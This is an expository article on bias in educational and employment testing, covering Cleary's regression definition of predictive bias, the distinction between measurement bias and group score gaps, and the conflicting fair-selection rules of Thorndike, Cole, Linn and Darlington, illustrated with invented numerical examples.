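# Test bias across groups: Cleary's definition, differential item functioning and the validity of automated scores

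## What a test score measures and what counts as bias

Test bias is systematic error in test scores, or in predictions based on them, that differs between groups of test-takers. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, have worked on it since the 1960s, when some of them began to check whether American college admission tests predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. They usually start from a gap in average scores between groups on the tests that universities and employers use for selection. The gap may reflect a real difference in what the test measures, which schools and society would need to address, or an error in measuring one of the groups, which the test's writers would need to fix. An institution may also use accurate scores in a way that excludes people for no good reason.

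Employers and schools now also use machine-learning models to score interviews, essays and résumés, and a gap between groups in those scores can have the same explanations. Telling these explanations apart requires a few concepts, and one invented example can illustrate most of them.

### From an ability to a prediction

Suppose an engineering school requires a mathematics test for admission because it wants to know how well each applicant reasons mathematically. Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, psychometricians' term for an attribute that nobody can observe directly. The test's separate questions or tasks are its *items*, and a fixed rule turns each applicant's answers into a *score*. The scores average 600, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 80. A year later, the school looks at the first-year grades of the students it admitted. These grades are the *criterion*,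 the later outcome that the test should help predict.

An applicant's score at any one sitting depends partly on luck, such as sleeping badly, guessing well or having practised the type of problem that turns up. Classical test theory writes the observed score as X = T + E, where T is the average the applicant would reach over many equivalent sittings and E is random error. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. If reliability is 0.90 and observed scores have a standard deviation of 80, the random error has a standard deviation of 80 × √0.10, or about 25 points, so a difference of ten points between two applicants means very little. High reliability does not prove that the test measures mathematics. If every question included a paragraph of difficult prose, weak readers would lose points at every sitting. That loss would be part of T, and could not be distinguished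 from a stable lack of mathematical ability by the scores alone.

*Validity* is about whether scores mean what their users take them to mean. ETS, a large American testing organisation, bases its fairness guidelines on the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1989 definition, in which validity is a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Each use of a test therefore has to be judged separately, because there may be good evidence for one use and none for another. Camara, Liu and Mattern (2025), in *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*, list selection, course placement, advising and school accountability among the declared purposes of US admission tests. They add that policy makers have also used the scores in ways the test makers never sanctioned, such as screening job applicants and judging teachers.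 Evidence that scores predict first-year grades supports using them for selection but has no bearing on whether they reveal good teaching.

For selection, the school needs to turn scores into expected grades. It takes the records of earlier students, plots each student's first-year grade average (on the American scale from 0 to 4) against the test score, and draws the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible in total. This is the *regression line*:

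predicted grade = a + b × score

The slope b equals r × (standard deviation of grades ÷ standard deviation of scores), where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose scores average 600 with a standard deviation of 80, grades average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and r is 0.40. Then b = 0.40 × 0.6 ÷ 80 = 0.003. The line always passes through the point for the average score and average grade, so the intercept a = 2.8 − 0.003 × 600 = 1.0. The predicted grade is 3.1 for an applicant with 700 points and 2.5 for an applicant with 500.

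Testers call the correlation r between a test and its criterion the *validity coefficient*. The name is a little misleading, because r measures only how closely grades follow scores, which is one of several kinds of evidence about validity. When r is 0.40, scores account for 16 per cent of the variance in grades (0.40 squared), and students' grades scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of about 0.55 grade points, so prediction errors of that size are common for individual students. Whether the test is biased depends on whether these errors average to zero within each group.

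### When an error becomes a bias

A score can let in something that does not belong to the construct, or miss something that does.

*Contamination*, also known as construct-irrelevant variance, is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025) gives the common example of a mathematics test with so much language that it tests reading instead.

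*Deficiency* means that the score leaves out part of the construct. A mathematics test made up entirely of quick calculations is deficient if the ability being measured includes setting up a problem, because the score doesn't reflect that skill.

Correlations with other measures help detect both faults. *Convergent validity* means that a score correlates well with other measures of the same construct. For instance, the engineering school's test should rank applicants much as a different mathematics exam does. *Discriminant validity* means that a score correlates less with measures of other constructs than with measures of its own construct. If the school's test correlates 0.80 with a reading test and only 0.60 with another mathematics exam, it probably measures reading more than mathematics.

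Contamination or deficiency biases a test only if it affects one group differently from another. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, noting that errors which inflate or deflate all scores regardless of group make an assessment inaccurate but not biased. For example, a tape measure with its first two centimetres cut off adds two centimetres to everyone's height, so every reading is wrong but nobody gains an advantage. If men keep their shoes on while women take theirs off, the comparison between men and women is biased. Similarly, wordy mathematics questions make scores less accurate to the same degree for two groups that read equally well, but they lower the scores of a group that includes many people who learned English recently.

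*Measurement bias* means that people with the same level of the construct get systematically different scores depending on their group. If θ is the level of the construct and g is the group, a test is free of measurement bias when the expected score E(X | θ, g) is the same in every group at every level of θ. *Measurement invariance* is stricter because it requires the full distribution of scores at each level of θ, including its spread, to be the same in every group. Both definitions compare applicants from one group with equally able applicants from another. Researchers cannot observe θ directly, so they have to find a stand-in for it.

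### Score gaps, measurement bias and predictive bias

Suppose now that the engineering school's applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, and that A averages 620 on the test and B 580. The *difference in group means* is 40 points. Researchers often divide such a gap by the standard deviation within the groups to get Cohen's d (here 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5), which they can compare across tests with different scales. They cannot tell from either number what causes the gap.

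Perhaps B's applicants know less advanced mathematics because their schools didn't offer it. Psychometricians use the word *impact* for a difference between groups in the distribution of the construct itself. In this case, apart from random error, the scores are accurate and one regression line fits everyone. B's students score 40 points lower and earn grades 0.12 lower (40 × 0.003), as the line predicts.

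Alternatively, the two groups may be equally good at mathematics, and the wordy questions may lower the scores of B's applicants by 40 points on average. The test then has measurement bias, which also distorts the predictions, because B's students earn the same grades as A's with lower scores. If the school fits a single line to all its students, that line runs between the two groups and predicts grades for B that are about 0.06 too low on average. A common prediction line that is systematically too high or too low for one group has *predictive bias*, the sense of "bias" that the psychologist T. Anne Cleary made standard in the 1960s.

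Either kind of bias can occur without the other. If the first-year textbooks and exams are as wordy as the test, and B's students lose 0.12 grade points to the same reading difficulty, both groups fall on one line again. The predictions are then right, but the test still understates how much mathematics B's applicants know. Conversely, the test could be flawless and both groups could average 600, while B's students more often work night shifts and earn grades 0.12 lower than expected from their mathematics. The common line is then 0.06 too high for B. Testers call this *overprediction*, and here its cause lies outside the test. Lecturers who marked B's students down unfairly would produce the same pattern in the data, which is one reason to ask how good the criterion is before deciding whether the test is at fault.

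| Cause | Gap in mean scores | Measurement bias | Average error of the common line for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has learned less mathematics | 40 points | No | None |
| Equal mathematics; wordy items cost B 40 points | 40 points | Yes | About 0.06 too low |
| Equal mathematics; wordy items cost B 40 points, wordy courses cost B 0.12 in grades | 40 points | Yes | None |
| Equal mathematics; sound test; night work costs B 0.12 in grades | None | No | 0.06 too high |

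A 40-point score gap between groups can occur with or without measurement bias, and with or without predictive bias. A test with no gap can still predict wrongly for one group.

### Why unequal averages are not proof of bias

Booth and colleagues remark that a ruler that shows men to be taller than women on average is not biased, because the difference is real. A ruler that gave both sexes the same average height would be faulty.

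The American testing profession applies this reasoning to its own tests. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, together with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition, from 2014, states that group differences "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias" but "do not in themselves indicate that a testing application is biased or unfair". The second point follows from the definition of measurement bias, which compares people of equal ability and makes no assumption about how many able people each group contains. If test makers had to produce equal averages, they would have to hide any real difference in what people had been able to learn.

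NCME used this passage in a public dispute. Critics had asked the Regents of the University of California, the university's governing board, to stop using admission tests, partly because racial and income groups score differently on them. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) compared this with blaming a thermometer for global warming, and pointed to unequal schools, teachers and courses. The comparison is logically sound, since an accurate instrument can show a gap. But people trust thermometers because they have checked them against other thermometers, and the statement offers no such check of the tests. NCME also goes further than the *Standards* by asserting that unequal educational opportunity causes the score gaps. That may well be true, but a difference in averages cannot establish either that cause or bias.

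The university had meanwhile set up a faculty task force to look at its own data. According to Camara and colleagues, who work for testing organisations, the task force reported in 2020 that test scores were the best single predictor of academic success at the university, and that they predicted well in all major subgroups and better for underrepresented minorities, first-generation students and students from low-income families. It advised against making the tests optional. The Regents made them optional anyway, and the university stopped considering scores in admissions under a legal settlement in May 2021.

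The task force's findings are strong evidence that the scores carry some information about disadvantaged students, but they are less decisive about bias. A strong correlation within a group means that grades there follow scores closely, but a common regression line can still predict grades that are too high or too low for that group at every score. A test can also predict grades well and still have measurement bias, as the example of the wordy textbooks showed.

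### Bias and unfairness

Whether a test is unfair is a judgement about how an institution treats people, which statistics can inform but not settle. Booth and colleagues describe fairness as a subjective evaluation that varies between cultures and societies. People may find an unbiased measure unfair or not object to a biased one. Some care most about who gets the places, while others care most about the procedure or the explanation given to rejected applicants. Even people who consider only who gets the places disagree about whether to divide them equally between groups, in proportion to merit, or according to need.

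In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues find four meanings of fairness in the *Standards* and in a companion set of principles for personnel selection: equal outcomes for groups, equitable treatment during testing, comparable access to the construct, and the absence of measurement and predictive bias. "Access" means that test-takers can show the ability being tested without irrelevant obstacles. A blind applicant, for example, gets the mathematics questions in braille. Tay and colleagues keep equal outcomes separate from measurement bias for the same reason that applies to the ruler. They also ask whether the construct is a fair basis for selection, which measuring it accurately does not settle. A university could measure height perfectly, but it still shouldn't admit students by height. The engineering school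 has a better case for selecting on mathematics, because engineers need it. Even people who accept that every score is correct may object that this rewards applicants for schooling their parents could afford.

The testing profession now gives test developers more responsibility for fairness than it did in 1999. According to the Center for Assessment, the 1999 edition of the *Standards* reported little or no consensus on what fairness in testing was and left the matter mostly outside developers' work. The 2014 edition made fairness a foundation of testing, alongside validity and reliability. Under that edition, developers should measure the same construct in everyone, produce scores that mean the same thing for everyone, and keep irrelevant personal characteristics from helping or hindering anyone. ETS quotes the 2014 edition's statement that "fairness is a fundamental validity issue". By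 that principle, a mathematics test whose wordiness lowers one group's scores is both inaccurate and unfair. Developers' responsibilities may change again in the next edition. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the committee that is to revise the 2014 text.

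## 1964–1971: Cleary defines bias as errors of prediction

The United States passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, and tests used for hiring and college admission came under suspicion almost at once. Title VI of the Act forbade universities and other institutions that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Title VII forbade employers above a certain size to discriminate on those grounds or by religion or sex. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace a decade of research back to the question of whether ability tests discriminated in ways that the new law prohibited.

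Many people thought that tests discriminated. A 1968 publication of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights collected some of the complaints. An advisory committee to California's fair employment agency wrote that employers, often out of habit or feeling, were turning away minority applicants who could have learned and done the work. In a guide for employers, the Potomac Institute said that psychological tests tended to have little to do with the job and screened some people out for the wrong reasons. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, supporters of testing worried that colleges and employers would fall back on interviews and similar methods, which leave more room for personal prejudice. The two sides had no agreed measure of whether a test discriminated.

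### Equal chances of success

In 1966 Robert Guion, a psychologist who worked on employment testing, proposed that unfair discrimination exists when people with "equal probabilities of success on the job" have "unequal probabilities of being hired". Nancy Cole quotes this definition in *Bias in Selection*, a survey of definitions for the American College Testing Program. Guion regarded illegal discrimination as largely an ethical matter, but thought that meeting one's ethical responsibility "begins with technical competence".

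Guion compares applicants who have the same chance of success, so unequal hiring rates or average scores for two groups do not by themselves show whether an employer discriminates unfairly. If applicants from both groups have an 80 per cent chance of success at a score of 60, but the employer demands 70 points from one group only, that is unfair discrimination by Guion's definition, even if both groups get the same number of jobs.

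However, nobody observes a probability of success. An employer sees only whether a person succeeded or failed, and has to estimate the probability from the records of other people who seem similar. The estimate depends on what counts as similar. For example, 70 of every 100 people with a score of 60 might do well, but 85 of every 100 with that score and two years' experience might. Both figures can be correct, so two applicants with the same score can have equal or unequal estimated chances, depending on whether the employer recorded their experience. Rejected applicants also leave no record of success or failure, so the estimate comes only from people who met some earlier standard for hiring. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Guion recognised that the selector needs a sophisticated model of success at the time of selection.

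### From correlations to errors

Research on college admission had so far mostly examined the simpler question of whether scores correlated with grades as well for Black students as for white ones. Campbell (1964), in *Testing of Culturally Different Groups SAT*, reviewed how well tests predicted the performance of Black students in segregated and integrated colleges. One study of freshmen at eight Black colleges found median correlations with first-year grades of 0.50 for the verbal part of the SAT, the main American admission test, and 0.47 for the mathematical part, similar to those in other populations.

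Angoff (1971), in *The College Board Admissions Testing Program*, a technical report on the SAT, gives figures for Black and white students who entered Georgia's public colleges in 1963, when the colleges were still largely segregated. The best combination of the two SAT scores had a median correlation with grades of 0.465 across six groups of students at three Black colleges, and 0.50 across 16 groups at nine white ones. The similarity is rather impressive, because scores at the Black colleges varied only about half as much, and a narrower range of scores normally lowers a correlation.

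But these correlations came from colleges with different teachers and grading, so they could not show whether Black and white students with the same score would earn the same grades at the same college.

In 1963, Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin published a study of Black students who had applied for aid to attend integrated colleges between 1952 and 1956. They suggested that the SAT might not be a valid predictor for these students. They found that it separated graduates with high averages from graduates with low ones, but did not separate students who graduated from those who left. They also reported that the students did far better than expected from their scores. If that was true in general, colleges that relied on the SAT were underestimating Black applicants.

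Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, a report for ETS, had doubts about Clark and Plotkin's evidence. Complete records existed only for a highly selected part of the sample, which would weaken any correlation. Clark and Plotkin had also weighted grades from every college equally, although Campbell had pointed out that the colleges varied widely in selectivity. An able student at a demanding college could have lower grades than a weaker student elsewhere. Cleary still thought that a discrepancy of this kind deserved a proper investigation.

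Under Cleary's definition, a test is biased for members of a subgroup if, when it is used to predict an outcome it was meant to predict, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". She meant errors in predictions from the common regression line, whether too high or too low. A college can calculate these errors, unlike a probability of success, from its own records.

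Cleary remarked that "bias" in this sense might suggest "unfair", particularly where the prediction is too low, but her definition treats predictions that are too high as equally biased.

### How to compare two regression lines

To apply the definition, a researcher regresses grades on test scores separately in each group, then compares three features of the results.

The first is the *error variance*, the spread of actual grades around each group's own line. If the spreads are unequal, the test predicts more precisely for one group than for the other. Researchers had long known of such a difference between women and men. Angoff cites a 1951 reanalysis of seven studies in which prediction errors were typically smaller for women than for men at the same college. Unequal spreads alone do not make the average prediction too high or too low for either group, but the standard statistical tests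 of the other two features assume equal spreads.

The other two are the lines' *slopes* and *intercepts*. If both match, the lines are identical and one equation fits everyone. Otherwise, the common line is wrong for at least one group over part of the range.

Researchers now usually make the comparison with a single equation, known as *moderated regression*:

Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG

Y is the grade, X is the score, and G is the group, coded 0 for A and 1 for B. For students in A, the last two terms are zero and the line is b0 + b1X. For students in B, it is (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)X. So b3 is the difference between the slopes, and b2 is the vertical distance between the lines where X is zero. The SAT scale starts at 200, so no one scores zero, and researchers usually subtract a central score from X first. Then b2 is the distance between the lines for a typical applicant.

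To test whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, the researcher fits the common line, with b2 and b3 left out, and then the full equation. If S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors from the two fits and N is the number of students, the test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₁ ÷ (N − 4)]

The 2 is the number of coefficients the full equation adds, and the 4 is its total number of coefficients. A large F means separate lines fit the grades noticeably better than a common one. The researcher then examines b3 alone and, if the slopes seem equal, refits the equation without b3 and examines b2. Cleary used analysis of covariance, an older layout of the same calculation.

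Lecture slides by Newsom (2025) set out the four possible outcomes: neither the intercepts nor the slopes differ, only the intercepts differ, only the slopes differ, or both differ. When only the intercepts differ, the lines are parallel and one group does better at every score. Unequal slopes are harder to fit to Cleary's wording, because the lines may cross within the range of real scores. The common line can then be too high for B's strongest applicants and too low for its weakest, with errors that cancel out across the group. Whether such errors are "consistent" is open to argument. Later writers tend to avoid the problem by changing the definition. For instance, Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, define predictive bias as different regression equations for different groups.

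In an invented example of overprediction, a college has 800 students from group A, who average 550 on the test, and 200 from group B, who average 450. Within each group, test scores have a standard deviation of 80, and grades average 0.30 higher for each additional 100 points. Among students who score 500, the average grade is 2.70 in group A and 2.50 in group B. With X measured in hundreds of points above 500, the moderated regression gives b0 = 2.70, b1 = 0.30, b2 = −0.20 and b3 = 0.

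The college ignores groups and fits one line to all 1,000 students. This line is steeper than either group's own, at 0.34 per 100 points, because B has both lower average scores and lower average grades than A. It passes through 2.65 at a score of 500. It predicts a grade of 2.48 for the average member of B, whose actual average is 2.35, so it overpredicts B by about an eighth of a grade point. It underpredicts A by only 0.03, because A has more students and therefore more influence on the line.

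If the college had worked out its equation from A's students alone and used it for everyone, as a mostly white college might well have done in the 1960s, it would have overpredicted B's grades by the full 0.20.

The remedy is to predict each group's grades from its own line, and Cole points out that Cleary's definition requires this whenever the lines differ. At the invented college, removing the bias this way would hurt B, the group with the lower scores. An applicant from B would need a score of 567 for a predicted grade of 2.70, while an applicant from A would need 500.

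### Three colleges

To apply her definition, Cleary needed colleges where enough Black and white students took the same courses under the same teachers, but such colleges were hard to find. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had. When some colleges counted, they found too few for an analysis, a scarcity Cleary called disturbing. Most colleges also kept no record of students' race.

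She settled on three institutions. The first was a state-supported institution in the East with about 5,000 male students. Two judges independently sorted the students by race, using identification photographs from the school's files. A third judge reviewed their disagreements, and students the judges still could not agree on counted as white. Cleary then checked the results against a list of Black students from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The judges had missed one student on the list, whom she reclassified as Black. They had also identified five students as Black who were not on the list, and she kept that classification after another look at the photographs. The judges' classifications largely agreed with the list, but the method could only capture what race a student appeared to be.

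The second college, also in the East, was state-subsidised and had about 10,000 full-time students. Two people again examined photographs and found 148 Black students, 84 of them freshmen in liberal arts. The third college was in the Southwest. Hutchinson and Mitchell mention an admissions office as another source of information on race, presumably this college's.

Cleary used verbal and mathematical SAT scores to predict the criterion, college grade average. She also used high-school class rank where she could get it, since colleges generally used it together with SAT scores. At the first college, she compared all the Black students with two samples of white students, one random and one in which each white student matched a Black student in curriculum and year of study. The matched sample guarded against the possibility that Black students had chosen courses with harsher or more lenient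 marking, which alone could have separated the regression lines.

Cleary found no significant differences between the regression lines at the two eastern colleges. At the southwestern college the lines differed, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased at one of the three colleges, in favour of Black students. According to Angoff, Black students at that college got slightly lower grades on average than white students with the same score.

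The result from the Southwest counts against the idea that the SAT generally underpredicts the grades of Black students. The two null results are weaker evidence, because at least one of these eastern comparisons was small. Angoff notes that two of the three colleges had adequate data on fewer than 100 Black students. With 80 students in each group, and grades that scatter around the regression line by 0.55 points as at the engineering school, a researcher would miss a true gap of 0.10 grade points about four times in five. Cleary drew no general conclusion, because three colleges could not represent the full range of colleges in the United States. Most later writers cite her article about the study, *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1968), published in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*.

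### Thirteen more institutions

In *Test Bias* (1971), George Temp repeated the comparison for ETS at 13 integrated institutions. The equation included both verbal and mathematical scores, which makes the regression line a plane, but the comparison works the same way. Temp paid particular attention to the fear that an equation suitable for white students would underpredict the grades of Black freshmen.

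At many of the institutions, a single plane did not fit both groups, so the SAT was biased there by Cleary's standard. But when Temp used equations suited to white students, the predicted grades for Black students as a group were about equal to their actual grades or higher. The bias was therefore mostly in the opposite direction from what critics had feared. Temp did not think the evidence justified a conclusion for every institution and urged admissions officers to study their own students routinely.

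Cole reviewed these findings alongside Cleary's and those of Bowers (1970). The studies rarely showed the pattern that had most worried writers on bias, a minority line parallel to the majority's and above it. With such lines, a college that used the majority's equation for everyone would underpredict minority students' grades. Sometimes the two lines were instead similar, and minority students had lower averages on both the test and the grades. In other cases the minority line had a gentler slope, or the majority line lay above it over the range of scores that mattered in practice.

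The SAT may still have underestimated Clark and Plotkin's students. They went to different colleges from the students in the later studies, a decade or more earlier, and they may have been unusually determined, since they had sought out an organisation that helped them get there. But the later studies undermine the claim that colleges in general could expect better grades from Black students than their SAT scores predicted.

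Hutchinson and Mitchell read Cleary as treating bias as a property of the test itself, whereas later writers located it in how institutions use the scores. Cleary was concerned with the test, but her results, like Temp's, varied between colleges even though the test was the same. A finding of bias by her method therefore applies to a test together with a particular college and its grades.

### What Cleary's definition takes for granted

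Anyone who applies the definition assumes that grades accurately record what students achieved, and so treats any difference between a predicted grade and an actual one as an error in the prediction. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT is biased but less so than the grades. Suppose that, at the invented college, the test understates the ability of B's students by 40 points, which is worth 0.12 in grades, while unfair marking lowers their grades by 0.32. B's line will then lie 0.20 below A's, as in the example. The regression analysis would indicate that the test favours B, although both the test and the marking put B at a disadvantage. Comparing regression lines cannot reveal flawed criteria, which researchers took up as a separate problem.

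This method also does not examine individual questions, because only the total score enters the equation. If ten questions were unfairly hard for B and ten others were unfairly hard for A, the total might still predict well for both groups. Cleary turned to the test as a whole because she and Thomas Hilton had already examined the questions of the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and concluded that any discrimination in the test was not mainly due to particular sets of items.

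Colleges also have grades only for the students they admit. The lines describe how scores relate to grades among those students, some of whom got in because of their scores, and a college has to assume that the same pattern would hold for the applicants it rejected.

Comparing regression lines nevertheless became a standard way to look for bias. Meade and Tonidandel (2015), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, call it a central approach in the field, though one with numerous shortcomings. Researchers would later show that its statistical tests can miss real differences and that overprediction can arise even when a test measures both groups equally accurately. The first influential objection, which had little to do with statistics, came from Robert Thorndike in 1971. He argued that even when one line fits both groups, a college that uses it to select students may admit a smaller share of the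 lower-scoring group than the share who would have succeeded.

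## 1971–1976: Rival definitions of fair selection and why they conflict

Thorndike's article *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* began an argument about how an institution should choose between applicants from groups with different average scores. Psychologists and statisticians proposed about a dozen definitions of fair selection between 1971 and 1976. Most are simple ratios that sound reasonable, but an institution that satisfies one usually has to violate the others.

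### Thorndike: places in proportion to successes

Thorndike considered the case where Cleary's condition holds, so that one regression line fits both groups, but one group averages lower on both the test and the criterion. Cole worked through an example that corresponds to one in Thorndike's article. An institution has 100 places for 400 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants. The test correlates 0.5 with later performance, and the minority group averages one standard deviation lower on the test. Half the majority applicants would succeed if admitted, as would 31 per cent of the minority applicants. If the institution takes the 100 highest scorers, it admits 23.9 per cent of the majority applicants and only 4.5 per cent of the minority applicants. A minority applicant is therefore about 60 per cent as likely as a majority applicant to succeed if admitted, but less than a fifth as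 likely to be admitted.

This happens because the test is an imperfect predictor. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of one standard deviation in scores between the groups goes with a gap of only half a standard deviation in performance. A high cutoff on the test therefore excludes far more of the lower-scoring group than a similar cutoff on performance would.

Thorndike proposed that an institution should set its cutoffs so that each group's share of applicants selected is proportional to the share who would succeed. If x_g is the cutoff score for group g and y\* is the lowest performance that counts as success, then

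P(X ≥ x_g) ÷ P(Y ≥ y\*)

should be the same in every group. In Cole's case, the institution would admit 13.3 per cent of the minority applicants and 21.6 per cent of the majority applicants, the same proportion as 31 to 50. To do that it would need a lower cutoff for the minority group. Thorndike accepted this because he thought that a judgement of fairness should concern the "fair use of the test scores" and not the scores themselves.

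The obvious objection to Thorndike's definition is that some minority applicants would get in ahead of majority applicants with higher predicted performance. Thorndike recognized this, writing that a definition based on individuals' predicted performance and one based on the distribution of performance in the groups "will always be in conflict". His ratio also counts only how many people the institution selects, so an institution could satisfy it by filling the minority group's places by lottery, even though most of the people admitted that way would fail.

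### Cole: equal chances for those who would succeed

Cole presented her own definition in 1973 as a refinement of Thorndike's. She thought that applicants who could succeed deserved a guarantee of fair treatment, and that their chance of selection should not depend on their group. In her *equal opportunity model*,

P(X ≥ x_g | Y ≥ y\*)

is the same in every group. The vertical bar means "among those for whom", so this is the share of potentially successful applicants whom the institution selects. A lottery for one group would normally violate this condition, because it would miss too many of the group's capable applicants.

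With the 100 places, a single cutoff would select 37 per cent of the majority applicants who would succeed if admitted, and about 10 per cent of such minority applicants. To select 32 per cent of these applicants in both groups, the institution would have to admit 16.4 per cent of all minority applicants, more than under Thorndike's rule. Successes among the 100 people admitted would fall from about 76 to 74.

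Cole's main argument concerned groups for which the test predicts badly. She contrasted her model with one that Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass had published in 1971 as a way to apply Guion's definition. Einhorn and Bass set each group's cutoff at the score where an applicant has some minimum chance of success, such as 70 per cent. If a test predicts poorly in one group, its members' estimated chances are all close to the group's average, and few or none reach 70 per cent. In one of Cole's invented cases, almost 16 per cent of the minority applicants could have succeeded, but an institution that followed Einhorn and Bass or chose by predicted performance would have admitted no minority applicants. Under Cole's equal opportunity model, it would have had to admit 17 per cent of them. She argued that applicants should not be disadvantaged by an institution's failure to find a good predictor.

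Cole's definition shifts that burden to the institution. If two groups have the same averages and spreads on both measures but the test predicts less well in one, the institution must admit a larger share of that group, and more of them will fail. In the two cases where the effect was largest, the expected success rates among all those admitted were 81 and 75 per cent, compared with 88 and 81 per cent under Einhorn and Bass's method. Cole considered such losses modest and recommended the model for wide use in colleges and employment. A college might tolerate six or seven more failures per 100 students, but an airline that trains pilots might not. She acknowledged that the argument for applicants is weaker where each place is very expensive. The model also treats a brilliant success and a bare pass as equally valuable.

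### Linn: equal success among those selected

In the same year, Robert Linn described a criterion that concerns only the people whom the institution selects:

P(Y ≥ y\* | X ≥ x_g)

has to be the same in every group. If 80 per cent of the people hired from one group do well, then 80 per cent of those hired from the other should too. An employer would then have no statistical reason to trust new staff from one group less than those from another. Linn introduced this criterion without advocating it.

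A rule that equalises the success rate among all selected applicants differs from Einhorn and Bass's rule, which equalises the chance of success at the cutoff. The two rules can conflict even when one regression line fits both groups. With a single cutoff in Cole's case, about 77 per cent of the selected majority applicants would succeed but only 74 per cent of the selected minority applicants, because minority applicants who pass the cutoff tend to pass it by less. To equalise the two rates, the institution would have to require higher scores from minority applicants, even though applicants with equal scores have equal chances of success.

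### One college, three answers

An invented example shows how much the definitions differ. A college selects the highest scorers within each group. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would succeed. The college selects 500 applicants from this group, and 400 of those selected succeed. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 would succeed, and the college must decide how many to select.

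| Selection | Succeed | Selected ÷ would succeed (Thorndike) | Potential successes selected (Cole) | Success rate among selected (Linn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from A | 400 | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 from B | 160 | 0.67 | 53% | 80% |
| 300 from B | 220 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% |
| 340 from B | 240 | 1.13 | 80% | 71% |

If the college selects 200 people from B, it satisfies Linn's criterion. But it turns away 140 of the 300 people in B who would have succeeded, compared with only 100 of 500 in A, so a capable applicant has a much worse chance in B.

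If the college selects 300 people from B, it satisfies Thorndike's definition, since it selects as many people from each group as would succeed. But 80 of those selected fail, and 80 who would have succeeded don't get in. Both the success rate among those selected and a potentially successful applicant's chance of being selected are lower in B than in A.

With 340, potentially successful applicants have the same chance in both groups, as Cole requires. The college now selects more applicants from B than the number in that group who would succeed, and 29 per cent of those selected from B fail, compared with 20 per cent of those selected from A. Lecturers might notice this and come to expect less of students from B.

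A little algebra explains the conflict. In any group, let b be the share who would succeed, s the share selected, t the share of potential successes selected, and p the success rate among those selected. The share of the group that the college selects and that then succeeds equals both t × b and p × s, so

s ÷ b = t ÷ p

Thorndike's ratio is Cole's rate divided by Linn's, so if two of the three are equal across groups, the third must be too. To match A on all three, the college would need 240 successes among 300 people selected from B, but the 300 highest scorers include only 220. It could do this only with a test that made fewer errors in B than in A, letting through 60 of the 700 people in B who would fail, or 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those in A.

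A perfect test would end the conflict, because the college could then select exactly the 500 and 300 people who would succeed. Most of the definitions also agree when equal shares of both groups would succeed and the test predicts equally well in both. Cole gives an example in which the minority group performs as well as the majority but averages one standard deviation lower on the test. Thorndike's rule, Cole's own rule, and selection by either predicted performance or chance of success all set a lower cutoff for the minority and select 20 per cent of each group. But studies of American colleges rarely found this kind of underprediction. More often, minority applicants averaged lower on both tests and grades, and in that case the definitions disagree.

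### Darlington's four correlations

In the article printed directly after Thorndike's in 1971, Richard Darlington compared Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions by rewriting both as statements about three correlations: between group and criterion (r_GY), between score and criterion (r_XY, the test's validity coefficient), and between group and score (r_GX). Given the first two, each definition of a fair test allows exactly one value of the third.

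Suppose the correlation between group and criterion is 0.2 and the test's validity is 0.5. If the groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.2 means they differ by about 0.4 standard deviations in performance. The last column of the table gives the corresponding gap in scores as Cohen's d.

| Criterion | Condition | Allowed r_GX | Score gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r_GX = r_GY ÷ r_XY | 0.4 | 0.87 |
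| 2 | r_GX = r_GY | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | r_GX = r_GY × r_XY | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | r_GX = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Criterion 1, Cleary's condition, requires that group and performance be uncorrelated among people with the same score, which is true when r_GY − r_GX × r_XY = 0. Criterion 2, Darlington's version of Thorndike's idea, requires the test to be as strongly related to group as performance is. Criterion 3 reverses Cleary's condition by requiring that group and score be uncorrelated among people who perform equally well. Cole noted that her equal opportunity model satisfies this criterion, although she reached it by a different argument. Criterion 4 forbids any correlation between group and score, and Darlington discussed it only briefly.

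Darlington's formulas show that a less valid test can separate the groups more and still count as unbiased under Cleary's definition. If the test's validity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, criterion 1 allows the correlation between group and score to rise from 0.4 to 0.8. This happens because Cleary's definition requires the difference in scores to account for the whole difference in performance. When a test predicts weakly, its regression line is shallow and each additional point predicts only a small gain in performance, so the groups' average scores must be far apart for a single line to predict both groups' average performance correctly.

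At a validity of 0.2, the lowest at which a test can pass, the allowed correlation is 1.0. Such a test only records which group each applicant belongs to. It predicts group A's average performance for everyone in A and group B's average for everyone in B. Its errors average zero in both groups, so it passes, though it cannot distinguish between two applicants from the same group. Freedom from predictive bias is therefore no evidence that a test is worth using, and an institution also needs to check the test's validity within each group.

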